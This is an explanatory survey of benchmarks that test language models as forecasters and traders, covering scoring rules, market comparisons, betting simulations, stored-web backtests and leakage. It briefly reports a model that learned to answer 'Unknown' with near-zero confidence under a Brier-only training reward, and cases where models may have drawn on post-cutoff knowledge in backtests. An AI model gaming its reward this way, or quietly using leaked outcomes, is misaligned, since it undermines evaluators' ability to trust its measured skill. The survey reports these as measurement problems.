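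The forecaster also states the probability p that its answer is correct. The ordinary Brier score would need a probability for every possible answer, and an open-ended question has no list of them. Chandak and colleagues therefore use a version for a single answer, in which higher is better:

- 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right
- −p² if it is wrong

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
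|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

If the answer has a true chance c of being right, the expected score is

c(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − c)p² = c² − (p − c)²

The second term is zero only when p = c, so reporting the probability honestly maximizes the expected score for a given answer. The first term is largest for the most likely answer, so naming that answer also raises the expected score. If an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, a forecaster who reports 40% scores 0.16 on average. Reporting 80% lowers the expected score to 0, and reporting 90% lowers it to −0.09.

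This rule gives no credit for a good second choice. A forecaster who thinks one candidate has a 35% chance and another 30% can submit only the first, and loses 0.12 if the second wins. FutureSim, a later benchmark, scores several proposed answers at once.

As a training reward, the rule also gives a model little incentive to guess when it is unsure. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct earns only 0.0025 on average, hardly more than giving no answer. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 5% answer to 0.0525, and the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding correctness alone was worse, because the model became so overconfident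 that its average Brier score was negative.

### How the trained model compared with larger ones

The finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, written from five news outlets that they had not used in training. They gave each model five passages from news articles published at least a month before the event, to limit leakage. Retrieval improved accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models.

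OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. OpenForecaster named the right answer more often than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but less often than several other large models. Its advantage in Brier score therefore came partly from better calibration. Training also helped other small models, raising the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points.

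The team also tested OpenForecaster on 86 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX. It had the highest accuracy by a wide margin, and its Brier score was close to the best. According to *OpenForecaster*, the team's summary on LessWrong, the larger models in this comparison have more than 100 billion parameters. With 86 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

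The result shows that training on forecasts can make up for a large difference in model size, but not that a small model can match the best forecasting systems. Chandak and colleagues included only models with knowledge cutoffs before May 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Unlike the agents on FutureX, the models they tested also could not run their own searches.

In a separate experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions, so the team added 2,000 of these to the final training set. OpenForecaster then improved on Metaculus questions too, but still did worse than a few larger models. A benchmark with only one type of question may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do on the other.

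### Do these questions cover only what made the news?

OpenForesight's questions, like Daily Oracle's, are biased towards things that happened. If the US government buys no stake in any company, the program never generates a question about which company the government chose.

One sample question in the OpenForesight paper is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The retrieved articles stop a month earlier, but a forecaster can tell from the question that a change is coming. Suppose that in June there was a 20% chance of a change by that date, and a 50% chance that Svyrydenko would get the job if the change happened. A forecaster asked in June whether she would be prime minister by then should have said 10%, but the right forecast for the question written from the news is 50%.

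A model can be well calibrated on such questions but badly overconfident that something will happen. Training on them could make this worse, because "nobody" and "none" would almost never be the correct answer.

Open-ended questions reduce the damage, however. Paleka and colleagues showed that a small model without any news could guess most answers to Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions from their wording. If an open-ended question reveals that Ukraine will have a new prime minister, the forecaster still has to work out who it will be.

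Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that using only news biases their dataset, and that newspapers report some events late, which makes the answers easier to find. They expect the late reporting to leave comparisons between models unaffected. The same argument would apply to the bias in which events become questions if every model benefited from it equally. However, OpenForecaster was trained on 52,000 questions written in the same way, while its larger rivals were not, so it may have learned to use hints that such questions tend to contain about their answers. The FutureX result is better evidence of forecasting skill because the program wrote those questions before the events, although there were only 86 of them.

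One remedy is to write questions from calendars of scheduled releases, as FABench does. This removes the hint that something will happen, since everyone already expects the release. But it excludes most of the surprises that led Chandak and colleagues to use open-ended questions.

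## Prophet Arena and Prediction Arena: forecasts judged against market prices and profits

Prediction markets list contracts on thousands of events, including many that appear on no release calendar, and each has a price that forecasters can try to beat. A model that consistently beats the price has presumably found something that traders missed and should be able to profit from it. Several benchmarks therefore compare models with market prices, and a few have them trade. So far, models have often forecast well without making a profit, and some have made money despite forecasting badly.

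### How Prophet Arena works

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market. Each day, a program adds 20 open events, favouring popular ones and a mix of topics. An event usually contains several yes-or-no markets. The NBA championship, for example, has one for each team that might win.

GPT-4o searches the web for news on each event, and the program adds the latest market prices. Every model receives the same news and prices, so differences in their scores reflect how they use evidence, not how well they search. Each new forecast is made halfway between the previous one and the event's close. If an event closes in 16 days, the models forecast 16, 8, 4 and 2 days before the close, and so on.

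Yang and colleagues score the forecasts in three ways. They compute the Brier score, averaging within each event first so that an event with 50 markets counts no more than an event with one. They also measure calibration error. For the third score, they simulate betting one dollar on every market, on whichever side is priced lower relative to the model's forecast, and report the average amount returned, where $1 means breaking even.

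The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models and highlighted five.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
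| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5's Brier score was slightly better than the market's, but the difference is well within the margin of error (±0.006 for each score). GPT-5 still lost almost six cents on every dollar. None of the five models broke even, and Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned less than the market baseline. The abstract nevertheless describes the models' returns as promising, and the paper says that leading commercial models consistently did better than the baseline.

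The betting rule probably explains part of the loss. It stakes a full dollar even when the model's forecast barely differs from the price, and it buys many very cheap contracts. If a contract is worth 2 cents and costs 3, the buyer loses a third of the stake on average.

### What news and timing contribute

On a sample of 100 events, Yang and colleagues varied whether models received news and market prices. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. Prices alone were almost as good as both, and adding news mainly made forecast quality less variable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* separately tested models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them news or prices. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the roughly 0.216 from always forecasting the average frequency of Yes.

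The models differed more in how well they combined evidence than in how well they extracted it. A language model graded their written reasoning on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 3.66 for extracting evidence from the news, but GPT-5 got 4.14 for combining it and Gemini got 3.19. Human graders who checked 170 forecasts mostly agreed with the automatic grades.

Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market was more accurate in the final hours, when traders could react to breaking news. Yang and colleagues left forecasts made in the last three hours out of their main results because those forecasts mostly test access to new information.

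Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, examined this pattern more closely. They had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close, with and without web search, and hid the market price. Their measure is the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive value means that the model beat the market. These are the results with search for four of the models.

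| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | −0.003 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | −0.071 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | −0.314 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | −0.621 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | −0.909 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did near the close. The decline in skill looks steeper than it is because the skill score depends on the ratio of a model's Brier score to the market's, and the market's score shrinks as the outcome becomes clear. If the market scored 0.02 near the close, a model that scored 0.037 would have a skill of −0.85, although the two Brier scores differ by only 0.017.

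The models also did best when traders were undecided. Seven of the ten beat the market when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest skill, at +0.301. All ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10 or above 90 cents. A trader could use this pattern because the price is visible before the bet.

The evidence is still weak. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the five forecasts on each market are not independent. TimeSeek is also a backtest that relies on date-filtered search, so later information may have leaked into the forecasts. Claude's early lead would have been slightly negative without search. GPT-5.2's early lead is harder to attribute to leakage, because it was larger without search (+0.125) than with it.

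### Why an accurate forecaster can earn nothing

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, the event's true probability is 70%, and each purchase costs another 3 cents in fees and spread (the gap between buying and selling prices). One forecaster estimates the probability at 62% and another at 85%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Action | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copies the price) | 0.2200 | No trade | 0 |
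| 62% | 0.2164 | No trade | 0 |
| 85% | 0.2325 | Buys at 63 cents | 7 cents |

The forecaster who says 62% is the most accurate of the three but doesn't buy, because the contract costs 63 cents and, by that forecast, is worth only 62. The forecaster who says 85% is less accurate than the market but still makes money on average, because the contract is worth 70 cents. This forecaster expects to gain 22 cents when the true expected gain is 7, but a trader needs only to be on the right side of the price by more than the cost of the trade.

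A model that copies the market price gets a respectable Brier score but makes no profit. Profit is therefore a useful check on benchmarks that show models the price, such as Prophet Arena and ForecastBench. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 largely repeated the price it was shown.

A more accurate forecast can even lose money when a less accurate one makes a profit. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, but it leads to a bet on No, which loses 10 cents per contract on average. The forecast of 90% leads to a bet on Yes, which gains 10 cents on average.

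### Sizing bets by disagreement

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) worked out how a forecaster must bet for better accuracy to lead to profit. Several of them also built Prophet Arena, and Kagan works for Kalshi, which benefits when people trade.

For a yes-or-no market and the Brier score, their answer is to buy contracts in proportion to the disagreement with the price. Let p be the forecast, q the price and o the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who buys 2(p − q) contracts, or the same number of No contracts if the result is negative, makes a profit before costs of

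2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is how much the forecaster's Brier score beats the market's. The last term is the squared disagreement with the price, which is never negative. Anyone who beats the market's Brier score over a series of such bets therefore makes money before costs. A less accurate forecaster can also profit if the disagreements are large enough to outweigh the worse score. In the example above, the forecaster who says 85% buys half a contract and gains 5 cents on average before costs, which is the sum of −1.25 cents for accuracy and 6.25 cents for disagreement.

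Gu and colleagues prove a general version for markets with many outcomes and for every strictly proper score. They also show that no other betting rule, apart from trivial variations such as doubling every bet, guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the market. Trading costs can still eliminate the profit.

Plausible alternatives fail even without costs. In one of their examples, an event has three possible outcomes.

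| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Price | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| True probability | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Both the forecast and the price are very inaccurate, but the forecast is closer to the truth. The forecast differs most from the price on outcome 1, and a forecaster who bets only on that outcome pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents. Under the proportional rule, the forecaster also bets heavily against outcome 2, which the market greatly overprices, and so makes money overall.

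Gu and colleagues then applied their rule to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. The table splits the simulated returns of some of the best performers into the same two parts, as percentages of the money staked. Letters mark different prompts.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | 27.4 to 50.9 |
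| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | 14.4 to 41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | 2.3 to 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% | −3.3 to 17.3 |

The first three models were significantly more accurate than the market, unlike GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market on the money it staked, but one version made a significant profit. Most of the 18 models lost money. The simulation assumes that a bet never moves the price, so returns would be smaller for anyone betting large sums.

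Gu and colleagues also ran a small live trial on Kalshi in April and May 2026. A trading agent using Gemini 3 started with $200 and had $360.67 after 26 days, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. The trial still shows that the method can make money after fees, which came to $26, at least when bets are small enough for the market to absorb.

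### Agents with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, could search the web and consult its notes, and decided whether to trade. Each model could put at most 15% of its account into one market. On Kalshi, the models chose from 29 series of markets that the researchers had selected. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange.

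| Model | Kalshi return | Share of settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

All six models lost heavily on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between them mainly to the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market, but GLM-4.7 lost the least while winning fewer than a third of its settled bets. The win rate is a poor measure of performance without the prices paid, since a contract bought for 20 cents needs to pay off only one time in five to break even. It also excludes positions sold before the outcome was known, and the models sold most of their positions that early.

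Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi were on the weather, such as the day's high temperature in New York or Miami. The test therefore mainly measured how well the models could bet on the weather. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after a run of successful bets on weather and finance. Five days later, it lost 9% in a single session when several related bets failed at once.

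Losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that comparison looks doubtful. By their own figures, the Kalshi accounts were already down 13.8% on average by 14 February and were down 24% at the end, so the loss in the overlapping weeks was probably much smaller. Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades, had the best Polymarket result of the six.

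Four newer models traded with imaginary money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%. Three days are far too few to compare the models. The simulation also filled every order, whereas orders on the real exchanges often failed because nobody would trade at that price.

### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) replays the 2023/24 season of the English Premier League. An agent starts with a simulated £100,000 and gets match and player statistics from earlier seasons. On each of 120 matchdays, it receives the bookmakers' odds, places at least one bet (a penny is enough) and then gets the results. It has no internet access and has to write its own statistical models. The odds include a margin of about 5.3% for the bookmaker, so the agent's forecasts must be clearly better than the odds for it to make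 money.

Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. On the bets they placed, all five models gave probabilities that were less accurate than those implied by the odds. Poor control of stakes made the losses worse.

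The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake. For a bet that pays r pounds of profit per pound staked and wins with probability p, the share is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

At even odds (r = 1), a bettor who thinks the chance of winning is 55% should stake 10% of their money. This gives the fastest long-run growth if the estimate is right. If the true chance is 50%, every bet is fair, but a bettor who keeps staking 10% will typically have lost about 45% of their money after 120 bets, because a 10% gain does not make up for a 10% loss. Professional gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

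Nearly all the models discussed the Kelly formula, but many did not apply it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate a quarter of the Kelly stake but never managed to call it. It ended the run by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the earlier seasons contained no Premier League results for the club. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way to handle newly promoted teams.

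A person with two years' experience of football modelling had a week to prepare and made 5.1% on 39 bets. By their own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so the profit is weak evidence of an advantage over the models. When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the checklist that experts used to grade strategies, its average return over three runs was −0.7%, which suggests better methods would have reduced the losses.

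### What a profit can prove

Profit depends on forecasts, stakes and trading costs, so a loss doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. Gu and colleagues' simulations imply that the same Claude Fable 5 forecasts that returned 29% under the proportional rule would have lost about 19% if the trader had bet only on the largest disagreement in each group of related markets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) likewise kept the forecaster fixed and found that choosing, sizing and limiting trades differently improved the results, though on a small sample. To isolate forecasting skill, a benchmark can apply one betting rule to every model's probabilities, as Prophet Arena does, but the results still depend on which rule is chosen.

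Luck is a larger problem. By a rough calculation, a model that pays 50 cents for contracts worth 53 would need about 2,200 independent bets of equal size for an 80% chance of a statistically significant profit. The six models in Prediction Arena settled 700 Kalshi positions between them, and many depended on the same weather, so they provide less information than 700 independent bets. KellyBench's five runs per model don't solve this, because they all use the same matches.

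Profits are also harder to interpret in small or thinly traded markets. Half of TimeSeek's markets had a total trading volume below about $35,000, and the models did best just after opening, when few people had traded. A model may be right that an early price is wrong but find only a few dollars' worth of contracts for sale. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays Kalshi's recorded orders with realistic fees and finds that agents that simply trade a lot can lose money through trading costs and losing bets.

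A live trading test also can't be repeated, since the next model will meet different prices and events. One solution is to test models on recorded markets. For *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) stored snapshots of Polymarket with the orders then on offer and news from the same time. They report testing seven models on the collection, which covers 38,666 markets on 4,997 events. Testers can use such records to give several models the same choices and estimate what each trade would have cost, but the records don't show how other traders would have reacted to a new order.

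Replays also bring back the risk of leakage. KellyBench replays the 2023/24 football season, which ended before the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. During one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but that it must rely on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to follow fixed rules and found no sign that the agents cheated. The heavy losses support this finding, but a future model's profit on the same season would be much harder to trust.

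## Bench to the Future: past questions with stored web pages

The safest way to test a forecaster on past questions is to use evidence saved before anyone knew the outcome. Football odds and market orders are easy to save, but saving web pages is harder because a forecasting agent may want to read any page. Searching for old pages afterward is a poor substitute, since the results can include later information. El Lahib and colleagues searched Google for pages from before each of 393 Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer.

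FutureSearch, the company that questioned FiveThirtyNine's backtest in 2024, tried storing part of the web instead. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) stores tens of thousands of web pages for each question, collected while the question was still open. Once the outcome is known, agents can search those pages as if the question were still open. The first version had 299 questions from 2025. FutureSearch published a second version with 1,417 questions in April 2026 and has since added a third.

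### How the stored web works

Agents search the store through RetroSearch, a program that imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, it handles each query in five steps:

1. It runs the query on the live web.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each page in the results.
3. It removes every page that has no stored copy.
4. It has a simple language model write a new preview of each remaining page from the stored text.
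5. It returns the results in Google's usual format.

The new previews are necessary because Google's own could quote a page's current version.

An agent can find only the pages FutureSearch collected, so an unusual line of research may turn up nothing. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, the paper on the second version, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 200 questions that had been hard for an earlier system. On 45% of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They cannot tell whether the stored pages lacked a crucial one, the agent reasoned badly, or the outcome was a surprise.

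The first step also lets later events influence the order of the results, a risk Gwern Branwen had raised in the dispute over FiveThirtyNine. El Lahib and colleagues report that Wildman and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. This bias is probably a much smaller problem than reading updated pages. Because the ranking is live, the same query may also bring up different pages on different days.

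Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts made with the store were comparable to those made on the live web while the questions were open. Liptay and colleagues report that their agents did better with the store than earlier agents had done with the live web, but their agents also used newer models. A comparison within one model is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.143 when it did its own research in the store and 0.141 when it worked from notes that another system had gathered on the live web. This suggests that using the store reduces accuracy very little, although the two research methods also differed.

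### What the second version measures

An automated system wrote 1,499 questions in October 2025 and resolved them in December. Liptay and colleagues removed 82 that were ambiguous, possibly resolved incorrectly or otherwise misleading. The benchmark stores about 10,100 web pages per question. Most questions are about politics, regulation, economics, conflicts and court cases, but one is about whether Pakistan would record 35 polio cases in 2025. About 27% resolved Yes, so always forecasting 27% would get a Brier score of about 0.198.

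Liptay and colleagues first let agents do their own research using the stored web pages. They then gave the same four models identical research notes and no search tool, to test their judgment separately from their research.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score, identical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
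| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 |

Opus was significantly better than the other agents when each did its own research. Grok had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, because its forecasts distinguished poorly between events that happened and events that did not.

With identical notes, Gemini came first and Opus got much worse. FutureSearch concludes that Opus is better at research and Gemini at judgment. Scores on the company's web-research tasks, introduced in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), support the claim about research, with Opus 4.6 now at 0.553 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.478. But Opus may have got worse partly because a model makes better use of research it has done itself.

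Liptay and colleagues say that the benchmark can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but that is a best case. The uncertainty in a comparison is smaller when the two forecasters are similar, because they tend to do well and badly on the same questions. In the paper's main comparisons, the narrowest 95% confidence interval is about ±0.0045, while the interval for Opus and Gemini is about ±0.0095. A true difference would have to be about 0.006 in the first comparison and 0.014 in the second to have an 80% chance of being detected. Both comparisons are still far more precise than the silicon-crowd study of 2024, which had only 31 questions.

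Small differences in Brier score can matter, but they are easy to overstate. Liptay and colleagues equate an improvement of 0.010 with being 10 percentage points closer on every question, which is true only if the better forecaster always gives the true probability. A forecaster whose probabilities are all 20 points off would also improve by 0.010 if it reduced the error to about 17 points.

### The reasoning behind better forecasts

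FutureSearch also built a stronger system that averages several runs, considers related questions and corrects its probabilities using past calibration. On the 1,367 questions that it and the main comparison agents completed, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus. A plain average of the four agents' forecasts achieved almost half of that improvement, scoring 0.125. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the system too closely to these questions.

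To see how its reasoning differed, they used a checklist of ten forecasting habits from the Good Judgment Project. In a randomised trial, training people in these habits improved their accuracy by 6 to 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the habits by how prominent they were in each written forecast. The table gives the percentage of forecasts in which each habit ranked in the top three.

| Habit | FutureSearch system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
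|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why the forecast might prove wrong | 37.8 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Allowing for unlikely shocks | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Looking for information | 38.0 | 94.3 | 84.4 | 97.4 |

Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters are more aware of what they might be missing, but the evidence is weak. FutureSearch's system writes its explanations to a fixed structure and the other agents don't have to, which the researchers admit probably affects the rankings. A habit can also enter the top three simply because another became less prominent. Among the single agents, Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.4, but its explanations gave less prominence to why it might be wrong.

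A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 when the model worked from the supplied notes, but the Opus agent scored 0.131 with or without the advice.

Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, chosen because they had the worst scores or did worst relative to FutureSearch's system. The experts thought most were good but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Sometimes the agent argued against an extreme outcome and overlooked a milder one that would also count. Sometimes it assumed that a past pattern would continue even though its cause had changed. It also misjudged what political and business leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said.

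One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of 2025. A two-week warning strike had begun on 13 October, too early to count. Opus gave a 72% chance, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next strike "will be total and there will be no going back". It had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, citing progress on five of the union's seven demands and the approaching Christmas holidays. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

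In another case, Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches about the bill, but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. FutureSearch's system gave 70%, treating the summit as a strong reason for the house to pass the bill. The house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. On a second attempt, Opus found information about the summit but still gave only 35%, so better research would not have been enough.

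### Judging reasoning after the event

These look like clear mistakes partly because we know what happened. If the Nigerian lecturers had gone on strike again, the Brier score would have been 0.08 for Opus's 72% forecast and 0.49 for the other system's 30% forecast. The experts would probably not have reviewed Opus's forecast, and the president's threat would look like the obvious clue.

Liptay and colleagues tried to limit hindsight by comparing Opus with a system that did not know the outcomes either. They also kept only errors that Opus made in two separate runs. This makes it harder to blame the agent for missing something that nobody could have known. But the outcomes still determined which forecasts the experts saw, so the review misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons, as they acknowledge.

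*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) relies on hindsight much more. It has 345 resolved questions and 14,141 stored articles, and agents can read only those dated before the simulated forecast date. It scores the answer, the sources and the reasoning separately. For the last two, after each question resolves, a program collects articles that explain the outcome, draws a graph of the events that led to it and picks the five events it rates most important.

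An agent's source score is the share of its cited articles that are also in this later collection. When an agent draws its own graph, its reasoning score is the share of the five key events that it includes with dates no more than a week off. Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out any that began before a model's knowledge cutoff. Unless stated otherwise, the forecast date was halfway between a question's opening and its resolution.

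| Setting | Correct answers | Source score | Key events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph without search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |

Search improved the answers, but drawing a graph did not. The reasoning scores are low partly because some key events used in scoring may happen after the forecast date, so an agent would have to predict both the event and its approximate date.

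With search and a graph, correct forecasts had a source score of 62.6%, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that correct forecasts are based on better evidence. However, the later collection explains what happened, so an agent that expected that outcome would tend to cite the same articles anyway.

The graphs also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted 336 of the 492 events they checked. They rejected 113 for factual errors, most often because the cited article did not support the event, and could not verify the other 43. Chi and colleagues say the graphs are not a perfect account of the causes, and the reviewers did not check every causal link.

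Hindsight is useful for checking facts, such as whether an event happened on the stated date or whether an agent misread a resolution rule, but it is bad for judging how much weight a clue deserved, because an improbable outcome can make sensible reasoning look foolish. A fairer test would be to have experts rate the reasoning on randomly chosen questions without knowing the outcomes, then check whether their ratings predict the Brier scores.

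### Hindcast: Reddit as the record of the past

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. It replaces live search with an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, so today's Google rankings cannot affect the results. The search program ranks posts by how similar their meaning is to the query, and the database blocks anything written after the forecast date.

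Choosing the questions introduced a different kind of hindsight. A language model that had been given each outcome searched the archive, and Ye and colleagues kept only the questions for which it found strong evidence pointing to that outcome. This ensures that the Reddit posts contain useful evidence, but it excludes questions on which they were misleading. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much Reddit would help with an ordinary set of questions.

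Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine small and medium-sized open models tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, with its score falling 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. Accuracy sometimes fell even when the Brier score improved. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer correct answers with Reddit (60.0%, down from 66.1%), but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it was less confident when wrong.

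Access to Reddit helped models most on questions about sports, awards and commodity prices. It did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs do not, and models without Reddit usually answered No. Models with Reddit found fans' excitement about a new release and treated it as evidence for Yes. Across eight models, Reddit changed 31 more answers to these questions from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

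Ye and colleagues argue that the test can stay current because new markets keep resolving. However, the archive ends on 31 January 2026, and for half of the questions the forecast date is already at least 23 days before the market's close. That gap will grow unless the team adds newer posts.

### How long a question set lasts

Storing pages does not stop a model from learning the outcome in training. Most leading models now have knowledge cutoffs later than the questions in the first Bench to the Future. The second set began to have the same problem almost immediately. Its questions resolved by the end of 2025, and when Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, it seemed to use knowledge from after the forecast dates.

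The third version, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions with forecast dates in late April and May 2026. Of these, 371 are numeric questions, which are scored with an extension of the Brier score to whole probability distributions. Each numeric question counts three times as much as a yes-or-no question. Some of FutureSearch's results from June to August 2026 follow.

| Forecaster | Reasoning setting | Knowledge cutoff | Score |
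|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch system | – | – | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | May 2026 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extra high | January 2026 | 0.132 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | April 2026 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | February 2026 | 0.137 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | July 2025 (estimate) | 0.149 |

The ranking does not show which company has the best forecasting model, because the Claude models reasoned at a higher setting than the OpenAI models. The scaffold can also affect scores. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software, at about four times the cost. The equivalent change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at its high setting.

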